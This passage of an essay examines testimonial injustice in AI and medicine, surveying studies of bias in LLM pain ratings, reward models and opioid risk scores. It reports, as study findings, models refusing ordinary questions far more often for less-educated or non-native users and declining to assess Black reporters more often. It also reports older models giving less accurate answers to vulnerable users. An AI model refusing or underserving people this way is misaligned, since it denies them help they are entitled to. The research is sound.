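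All these reports were about coloured chips, not pain or preference. The program could reveal a chip, but nobody can show a chatbot the back-pain patient's pain. The chatbot could learn from a diary whether she managed the exercises, but most people who ask for advice have no such record. If a company instead scored the model's trust in her report against a specialist's opinion of her pain, the model would learn to believe patients who agree with specialists.

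### Belief in what patients say

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) found much less difference between groups. Young and Matthews gave medical cases to 24 configurations of 17 models, changing only the patient's race and sex, which they either stated or suggested with a name. The models rated the patient's "true pain" from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give opioids. None of 1,386 comparisons with a white man was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings.

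The opioid results were less precise, and one part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model affected the recommendations far more than the patient's identity did. For the same white male patients, one configuration recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

The most direct evidence on whether models accept patients' reports comes from a pilot in which the case included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. Two of the four small models repeated the patient's number every time, and the others did so 83% and 61% of the time, with almost no difference by race or sex. Young and Matthews then removed the ratings, because a copied number can't reveal a disparity. But copying the number also means accepting the patient's report. The test was easy because these patients had conditions such as a broken thigh bone,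 and nothing in the cases cast doubt on them. A harder test would include a patient who rates her pain 9 while sitting calmly.

Models can also believe patients too readily. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), simulated patients insisted on mistaken ideas about their diagnosis, and the models playing clinicians accepted even made-up conditions. Patients have much less authority about their diagnosis than about their own pain, so a good model would take the back-pain patient's word on how much it hurts without also accepting her theory of the cause.

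In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) measured trust in a person rather than belief in what the person says. Across 43,200 simulations, five models made decisions such as how much to lend someone or how long to leave children with a babysitter. Age, gender and religion affected the models' decisions more strongly and systematically than they affected human participants' decisions. For example, some models consistently favoured older and male loan applicants. But a loan also depends on whether the borrower can repay it, so a smaller loan doesn't show that the model treated the applicant as dishonest.

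### Advice that changes with the speaker

Most research on identity measures how models treat people, which can't show whether the models accept what those people say as true. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) tested whether users' own conversations affect later answers by placing real conversations from PRISM before identically worded questions, such as whether to seek help for a symptom. Llama 3 and Qwen3 were generally more likely to send non-white users to a doctor than white users, and less likely to send older users than younger ones. Llama 3's answers differed significantly between Black and white users on nearly half the medical questions. The researchers chose questions on which each model was uncertain, so the effect is probably smaller on ordinary questions.

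A model that sends some people to a doctor more often may be taking their symptoms more seriously, or it may be assuming that they are at higher risk. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a larger study, by Omar and colleagues, with the same ambiguity. Nine models advised on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that varied the patient's identity. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. A doctor might recommend such an assessment because they doubt a physical complaint, or because they believe it and are worried about the patient's distress.

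The way patients tell their story also affects models' answers. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026), in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, had an AI model rewrite 1,000 medical cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one focused on worries about money and work and the other on family and tradition. Twelve open models got 36.5% of answers wrong for the clinical versions and 46.2% for the patients' versions. One patient denied having visual hallucinations by saying, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." Most of the models still chose a form of dementia known for such hallucinations, which looks more like misunderstanding the patient than disbelieving them.

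Telling the models to ignore the patient's voice closed only 14% of the gap. Having them first rewrite the account as a clinical note halved the gap, but the models sometimes invented plausible details. The patients' versions were longer and usually contained extra information, so tone alone may not explain the errors.

Less educated and less fluent users can get worse answers even when they aren't reporting anything about themselves. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before factual questions. On questions about common misconceptions, three older models were less accurate for less educated users and non-native English speakers. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of questions from users who were both, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. AI wrote most of the biographies and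 may have exaggerated the stereotypes.

*Lost in Translation*, a newer study by Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), suggests the problem persists. They tested 34 open models on writing tasks with prompts of varying fluency. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5. Each effect is small, but a user can be weak in several aspects at once.

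### Whether preference training is the cause

Tests of finished models can't separate the effects of preference training from the effects of the text the models first learned from. Arnold and colleagues blame training meant to prevent discrimination, and the models' sensitivity to particular words fits that explanation. But they didn't test any model before and after such training.

*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after post-training, which includes preference training and other steps. When asked directly, the original model agreed with statements linking "black" to negative things 49.6% of the time, and the trained model 8.1%. The researchers also had each model pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver". An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word 50% of the time. The original model did so 64.1%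 of the time and the trained model 91.4%. When names such as DeShawn replaced "black", the trained model's figure fell to 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the trained model is cautious when it identifies a question as being about race, but often treats "black" as just a colour. This is good evidence that post-training can reduce an obvious bias while strengthening a hidden one. However, the study concerns word associations, not belief in anyone's report, and it doesn't isolate the effect of people's ratings.

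Reward models can respond to identity too. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on public preference data, then gave them two copies of the same answer, one beginning "I am a woman" and the other "I am a man". A model trained on Reddit legal advice scored the woman's version higher about 90% of the time. They found such effects with several underlying models, so they attribute the bias to the preference data. Real answers rarely begin this way, and the study didn't test whether the bias carries over to a finished chatbot.

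The direction of these biases varies. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models matched people's preferences less well for African American Language and often scored it lower. But in *The Dialect Tax* (2026), the preferred dialect changed with the topic. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), one reward model favoured a distressed user most and another penalised the same user most, even though the answers were identical. The direction of a chatbot's bias may therefore depend on which reward model its developers used.

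Models may also overcorrect for bias. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), all 43 gender and racial biases that the researchers detected in six models favoured women or minorities. They suggest that safety training may have overcorrected, but say they have no direct evidence. One test they propose is to compare a model with its version from before post-training.

None of these studies tested whether discounting some raters makes a chatbot believe similar users less. Discounting can change a chatbot's answers, but that doesn't show how the chatbot treats a user's report. To find out, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same ratings, but halve the weight of raters with chronic pain in one copy. They could then give both copies identical reports of pain from users who mention a chronic condition and users who don't.

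## When believing someone less is an injustice

A company that gives the back-pain patient less credibility weight than her specialist hasn't necessarily wronged her. The specialist may know more about the question, or the company may have made an honest mistake. Fricker's account of testimonial injustice, applied to a system that learns from people, comes down to an argument with three premises:

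1. The person knows something, and the evidence for this earns her a certain amount of credibility.
2. The system gives her less.
3. The shortfall comes from prejudice about who she is.

If all three are true, somebody has wronged her as a knower. If only the first two are true, she has a credibility deficit, which may seriously harm her and the company but isn't a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense.

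### The premises in four cases

A spam filter that scores raters by agreement can remove the careful rater who objected to 30 comments that everyone else took as compliments. If she knows something about how such comments affect people, the first premise holds. The second also holds, because a removed rater has no influence. The third is doubtful, since the filter had no information about who she was and would have removed anyone who gave the same answers. In that respect the company is like Fricker's ethicist, who underrates a colleague after a careless search but doesn't wrong him. But if she objected because she is disabled and has heard such remarks all her life, the filter will tend to remove disabled raters, even though it never identifies them as disabled.

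When a trust score is learned from agreement, the first premise, that the speaker deserves a certain degree of belief, can fail. If three of ten raters want a chatbot to help people who are in pain to rest, they are saying how they would like it to behave, not claiming to know something, so they don't deserve any particular degree of belief. An algorithm that reverses their ratings may treat them unfairly, but in a way closer to miscounting a vote. If the same three people report that they couldn't get out of bed on their last bad day, they do know something, and the low score they got on the first question will still count against them.

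An expert standard that overrides users gives them less credibility than they deserve on some questions but not on others. A user deserves less credibility than a physician about whether two drugs are safe together, so giving her less is fair. She deserves more about whether she could follow the advice during a flare-up, but a checklist with no place for her answer gives her none. The physicians may have left that question out to save time, because nobody thought of it, or because they assumed that patients exaggerate. Only the last reason is prejudice, and the checklist doesn't show which reason they had.

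The third premise has its best support in the model that declined to assess a described speaker. Arnold and colleagues changed only the description of the reporter, and one configuration declined 46% of Black reporters and 9% of white ones. Here the first premise is harder to apply, because the model had no evidence of how reliable anyone was. But it knew no more about the white reporters, so the Black ones had a shortfall relative to them. (The reporters were simulated, so the experiment wronged nobody.)

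### Whether an algorithm can be prejudiced

The main objection to calling any of this testimonial injustice is that an algorithm, such as a filter that counts agreements, holds no prejudice against anyone. Herbert Greenleaf, by contrast, had a view of women that affected how he heard Marge.

One reply is that injustice doesn't always need an unjust hearer. Fricker herself describes social power that no one exercises, as when a group is in effect shut out of democratic politics though no person or organisation is excluding it. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, applied this idea to testimony, arguing that justice is needed both in individual listeners and in the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony. Exclusion becomes structural, in Anderson's words, when institutions shut people out "without anyone having to decide to do so".

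Unequal schooling can lead to this kind of injustice. Listeners often treat standard grammar as a sign that a speaker is reliable, and can do so without ill will. But if a group has had worse schools, listeners will believe its members less, so the earlier injustice will lead to a new one. Anthropic's choice in 2022 to keep the raters who wrote the most sophisticated conversations could have had a similar effect.

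Fricker has since accepted some of this. In an abstract for the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, Fricker describes a shift from a purely "transactional" idea of testimonial injustice to one that includes a structural kind, and credits Anderson. But Fricker has warned that the concept is useful only if it stays specific. The structural version drops the prejudiced hearer from the third premise, so it needs another way to tell an injustice from an unequal result. For example, a timing check that removes people who answer in three seconds might remove more young people than old, but that difference alone would hardly be an injustice to the young.

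The other reply is that an algorithm's designers choose to count agreement with the majority as reliability, and they can choose a different measure. If they didn't foresee that their filter would remove disabled raters, they seem to be in the same position as the careless ethicist. They are no longer in that position if they find out and keep the filter anyway. Kidd and Carel point out that, on Fricker's account, prejudice typically involves resisting evidence in a way that people can be blamed for. Designers who know what their measure does to a group and have a workable alternative but don't use it are resisting evidence, whatever they feel about the group.

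This suggests a version of the third premise that researchers can test on a machine. They can change only a person's identity and check whether the model gives her report a different weight, then check whether the difference persists once the model has evidence of her reliability. In Arnold and colleagues' repeated game, most of the models passed the second part of this test, because their racial gaps nearly disappeared once the models were given information about which reports had been true. A model that passes may still have done harm in the first few rounds, and most people who talk to a chatbot never reach a twelfth round.

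### Opioid risk scores

The best-known case of trusting a machine's output over a patient's word comes from American pain medicine. US states keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and many use NarxCare, a program made by Bamboo Health, to turn these records into a risk score for each patient. *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (Pozzi, 2023) discusses a woman called Kathryn, who had endometriosis, a disease that can cause severe abdominal pain. In July 2020, a hospital discharged her while she was still in a precarious condition. A member of staff mentioned the high risk scores in her chart, and her gynaecologist also stopped treating her. She knew she had never misused drugs, but saying so made no difference. The journalist Maia Szalavitz, who reported the case in *Wired*, wrote that the scores were probably high because of medication that vets had prescribed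 for Kathryn's dogs under her name.

Pozzi examines what doctors do when they can't check a patient's report. If a patient says her arm hurts and the X-ray shows a break, the doctor doesn't need to judge her honesty. With chronic pain there is often nothing to see, so doctors look for what Fricker calls markers of trustworthiness. In seventeenth-century England, being a gentleman was one. Pozzi argues that the risk score has become another. In a study Pozzi cites, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles, except for acute conditions they could verify. Bamboo Health says nobody should refuse medication because of its scores alone. Pozzi replies that doctors can lose their licence for overprescribing, so they have a strong incentive to follow a high score.

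Pozzi accepts that doctors may discount a patient's report for a valid reason. Whether a high score is a valid reason depends partly on how accurate it is. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, rebuilt the model from documentation that Bamboo Health published in 2023, and tested their versions on California's prescription database and on national insurance claims. They measured precision, the share of flagged patients who have the outcome that the model predicts. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 0.75, but the rebuilt models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32.

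The difference matters a great deal to someone in Kathryn's position. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that precision is the chance that a flagged patient is misusing opioids, and that 90% of misusers deny it, as does everyone else. After a denial, the odds of misuse are

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} \times 0.9$$

With a precision of 0.75, flagged patients who deny misuse are in fact misusing opioids in 73% of cases, so a doctor has good reason to doubt them. With a precision of 0.32, only 30% are, and a doctor who disbelieved them all would be wrong about seven in ten.

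Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their model may differ from the original NarxCare model. Their data didn't record overdose deaths, which NarxCare's developers used for training, so in California they used treatment for opioid addiction as a stand-in. The company may also use steps that it hasn't disclosed. But the original target is itself a problem, because a model trained on overdose deaths estimates a patient's danger rather than her honesty. A patient on a high dose may be at risk and still be telling the truth about how she takes her pills.

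The third premise is the most disputed here too. Pozzi says that the score takes account of criminal history, past trauma and the distance a patient travels, which would count against more heavily policed minorities and rural patients. But the features that Wang and colleagues took from the 2023 documentation all concern prescriptions, such as dose sizes and the number of prescribers and pharmacies. If that list is complete, the score's main bias is probably against people with complicated illnesses, who need to see many doctors. Pozzi's companion paper, *Automated opioid risk scores* (2023), treats this as a hermeneutical injustice instead. The system in effect defines seeing several doctors as "doctor shopping" for drugs and leaves the patient no way to give it another meaning. That describes Kathryn's situation well, since her prescription records may have been accurate and the error lay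 in how the system interpreted them.

Several scholars responded to Pozzi. In *The epistemic virtues of harnessing rigorous machine learning systems in ethically-sensitive domains*, Burns argues that nearly all these criticisms also apply to human doctors. Nobody can examine exactly how biased a doctor was on a particular day, but people could examine a well-built model, correct it and have others repeat the check. Burns accepts that current scores may not be good enough. Gillett thought Pozzi had idealised ordinary practice, and Nguyen thought the real problem was automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too much.

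In *Further remarks on testimonial injustice in medical machine learning*, Pozzi (2023) answered both Gillett and Nguyen. Pozzi agrees that doctors often treat patients unjustly without any software, but says that a faulty score spreads the same error much further and leaves patients with less chance to correct it. When one doctor is prejudiced, colleagues may notice and overrule him. Training could reduce automation bias, but a sceptical doctor would still face legal pressure to act on the score and would have little independent evidence against it.

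The rebuilt models give both sides some support. NarxCare uses logistic regression, one of the simplest and most easily inspected methods, so Burns is probably right that a score of this kind could be open to scrutiny, but it isn't now because the company keeps key parts secret. Wang and colleagues add that such tools have so far avoided the review that US regulators require before a medical device goes on sale.

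### The dispute over the concept in medicine

Some doctors doubt that testimonial injustice is a useful idea in healthcare. Nielsen, Nordgaard and Henriksen (2025), in *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare*, found no study measuring how common such injustice is. Writers on the subject rely on individual cases. Later papers often cite earlier ones for the claim that the problem is widespread, although the earlier ones acknowledged that they had no data.

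Nielsen and colleagues also question the cases. In one that Carel observed, a woman being stitched after childbirth told the doctor that it really hurt and asked about an anaesthetic. He said she didn't need one because he was nearly finished. Carel and Kidd concluded that he either hadn't fully registered her pain or hadn't thought it worth a response. But injecting an anaesthetic would also have hurt, and if only one stitch remained, two more pinpricks might have been worse than finishing without it. If so, he explained himself badly but didn't disbelieve her. The published account doesn't include either person's view of the exchange.

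This raises the question of whose testimony establishes a testimonial injustice. Some published cases rest entirely on an observer's description, and others entirely on the patient's complaint. Nielsen and colleagues argue that the patient's word can't be enough, because the third premise is about what was going on in the doctor's mind. They propose studying both, and point out that nobody has yet developed a measure. They add that the groups Fricker wrote about, such as women and Black people, are no less able to know things than anyone else, whereas delirium, dementia or psychosis can reduce a patient's ability to do so. Doctors also deliberately ignore some remarks as medically irrelevant, which isn't prejudice.

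In *What does epistemic injustice add?*, the psychiatrists Kious, Lewis and Kim make a more practical objection. They defend their argument, from an earlier essay, that looking after patients properly involves some doubt. They imagine a depressed man who denies a recent suicide attempt, although he has a nearly toxic level of a painkiller in his blood and marks around his neck. A doctor who took his word could let him die. They think that wrongly dismissing patients already violates ordinary standards of good care, and that fear of seeming unjust could make doctors pretend to believe what patients tell them.

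Kidd, Spencer and Harris (2023), in *Epistemic Injustice Should Matter to Psychiatrists*, reply that nobody in the field recommends taking everything at face value. They worry that once a person has a diagnosis, doctors may treat everything she says as a symptom of it. They point out that complaints have continued despite the existing standards, so the standards either aren't working or are part of the problem. Awais Aftab, in *What does epistemic justice add to good clinical practice?*, adds that "good clinical practice" has no authoritative manual and students pick up much of it informally.

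Kidd and colleagues refer to an enormous literature of patients' bad experiences that could often be interpreted as epistemic injustice. The critics object to relying on a possible interpretation. The available figures mostly concern the second premise. Kidd and Carel cite a 1984 study of 74 visits to the doctor in which patients spoke for an average of eighteen seconds before the first interruption, and only 17 finished their opening statement. The cancer trials found that doctors left out most patients' loss of appetite. These results show that information got lost, but not that prejudice was the reason, since hurry would explain them just as well.

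The critics seem right that widespread testimonial injustice in medicine is still a hypothesis. Researchers are only now mapping the evidence for some groups. *Understanding epistemic injustice among individuals with psychotic experiences*, for example, is the plan for a review. But such injustice isn't necessarily rare, because nobody has measured how common it is.

The missing measurement is much easier to make for AI systems. Researchers can present the same patient to a model thousands of times, changing only the skin colour, with no memory of earlier visits to affect its answers. They can't do that with a doctor. The results are mixed. Arnold and colleagues found large gaps in some models, while Young and Matthews found almost none in ratings of patients' pain. A company that wants to know whether its own model discounts people because of who they are has little excuse for not testing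 it.

### Believing too much

Kidd and colleagues discuss a woman they call J.N., whose doctors mistook her fears about her husband's fidelity for a delusion. Kious and colleagues suggest that the mistake may have been understandable. Kidd and colleagues answer that the doctors dismissed her partly because they gave too much credibility to her husband, who had told them she was delusional.

In the same reply, they say that injustice can also lie in how credibility is distributed, even without any specific act of discrimination. Fricker resisted treating credibility as something to share out, but that treatment fits a reward model, where only relative weight matters. A company that wanted to avoid wronging patients would have to check that nobody had reduced their weight, and also whether the specialists had earned their extra weight on the questions where they had it.

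Deferring to people can also fail them. Suppose the back-pain patient has a flare-up at three in the morning and asks a chatbot to help her write a message telling her physiotherapist that she is giving up for good. The chatbot should believe that she is in pain and wants to quit, but believing her doesn't oblige it to write the message at once.

Weidmann-Hügle and Monteverde (2022), in *Clinical Ethics Consultation in Chronic Illness*, make a similar criticism of hospital ethicists. In difficult decisions, the ethicists mainly ask what the patient wants and whether she is capable of consenting. That is sensible in an emergency, but someone who has lived with an illness for years has worked out how she wants to live with it, and a quick question about her wishes misses most of this. The chatbot could ask whether she has felt the same on better days, or offer to draft the message now and revisit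 it in the morning.

The danger is that anyone can override a person by claiming to know what she "really" wants. Whether the chatbot is doing this depends on whose evidence it uses. If it waits because of what she said last week, it is weighing one of her reports against another. If it waits because a specialist thinks she should continue, it is substituting someone else's judgement for hers, and should say so. Either way, the decision about her physiotherapy is hers. Doctors do sometimes act against a patient's will, for instance by admitting someone who is a danger to himself, but quitting a course of exercise is far less serious.

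### Conditions for a fair discount

Four conditions could help separate a fair discount of someone's testimony from an unfair one: its grounds don't depend on the person's identity or on whether they agree with the majority, it applies to only one kind of question, somebody checks it against outcomes or later reports, and the person can contest it.

Race has no bearing on whether someone can report a symptom, but delirium does, and a doctor who ignored it would be careless. Many diagnoses fall in between. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry* describes a hypothetical patient who asks an emergency department for help with distressing suicidal thoughts. A model rates the case as not urgent because of an old diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and the department sends the patient away. Even if such a diagnosis is informative on average, it shouldn't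 outweigh evidence about the person who is asking.

Suppose that half of the people with some diagnosis are right about their symptoms 90% of the time and the other half only 50%, so that the group average is 70%. If one of them makes five statements that a doctor can check, and all five are true, the chance that she belongs to the reliable half is

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.9^5 + 0.5^5} \approx 95\%$$

Her expected reliability is now about 88%. A system that keeps her at 70% is judging her by her group after it has better evidence about her.

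When people judge which of two photographs shows an older person, agreement is useful evidence of who is paying attention, so ruling it out altogether would be too strict. Discounting a rater becomes unfair when low agreement is the only ground and the minority may have noticed something the majority missed. A company could use low agreement to decide whose work to read more closely, and discount a rater only for problems it finds there.

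If a discount on someone's testimony must be limited to one kind of question, a system can't use an overdose score to measure honesty or apply a single trust value to both taste and symptoms. This condition is the easiest to state and probably the hardest to meet, because each kind of question needs its own data.

Discounts can't always be checked against outcomes, because a discount can prevent the outcome that would correct it. Once the hospital had sent Kathryn away, it couldn't learn whether she would have taken the drugs safely. A company that drops a rater never sees how the chatbot would have behaved if it had been trained on her ratings too. The only remedy is to act on some discounted reports anyway, in cases where a mistake would do little harm, and see what happens.

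The right to contest a discount matters most when the other safeguards have failed. Pozzi describes a "contestability vacuum" around the risk scores, in which patients can't get an inaccurate one corrected. In *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, Fricker argues that people aren't politically free unless they get a fair hearing when they complain, so complaints panels also need to treat testimony justly. If the person who handles Kathryn's appeal sees her risk score first, they will discount her complaint about it. An appeal has to reach someone who can look at other evidence and has the power to change the result. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that such control requires changes in who holds power over these systems. A company could begin by telling raters why it removed them and letting them explain.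 One drawback is that spammers will appeal too, though few of them could give a reason for each of 30 objections.

Some of these conditions stop working when no independent truth exists, as with whether a remark is offensive or how chatty a chatbot should be:

| Condition | Where a fact could settle the question | Where no independent truth exists |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds independent of identity and agreement | Tests of knowledge and attention can both justify a discount | Only carelessness or dishonesty can; a score for accuracy just measures agreement with somebody |
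| One kind of question | Weight follows who knows more | Weight can follow who is affected, but not who is right |
| Check against outcomes or later reports | Outcomes show who was right | Outcomes can't; later reports show only whether someone has changed her mind |
| Right to contest | She can show that the system was mistaken about her | She can show that she was careful, or dispute whose views the company chose to count |

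Disabled raters in India and the United States disagreed about which remarks were ableist, but neither group was inaccurate. If a company gives the Indian raters less weight, it can defend this only as a decision about who its product is for, not as a judgement of their reliability.

The back-pain patient's report about her bad days fits neither category. She can be wrong about what she could manage, but the main way to check is to look at what she says and does on other days. Any fair reason to believe her less would therefore have to rest largely on evidence she supplies herself.
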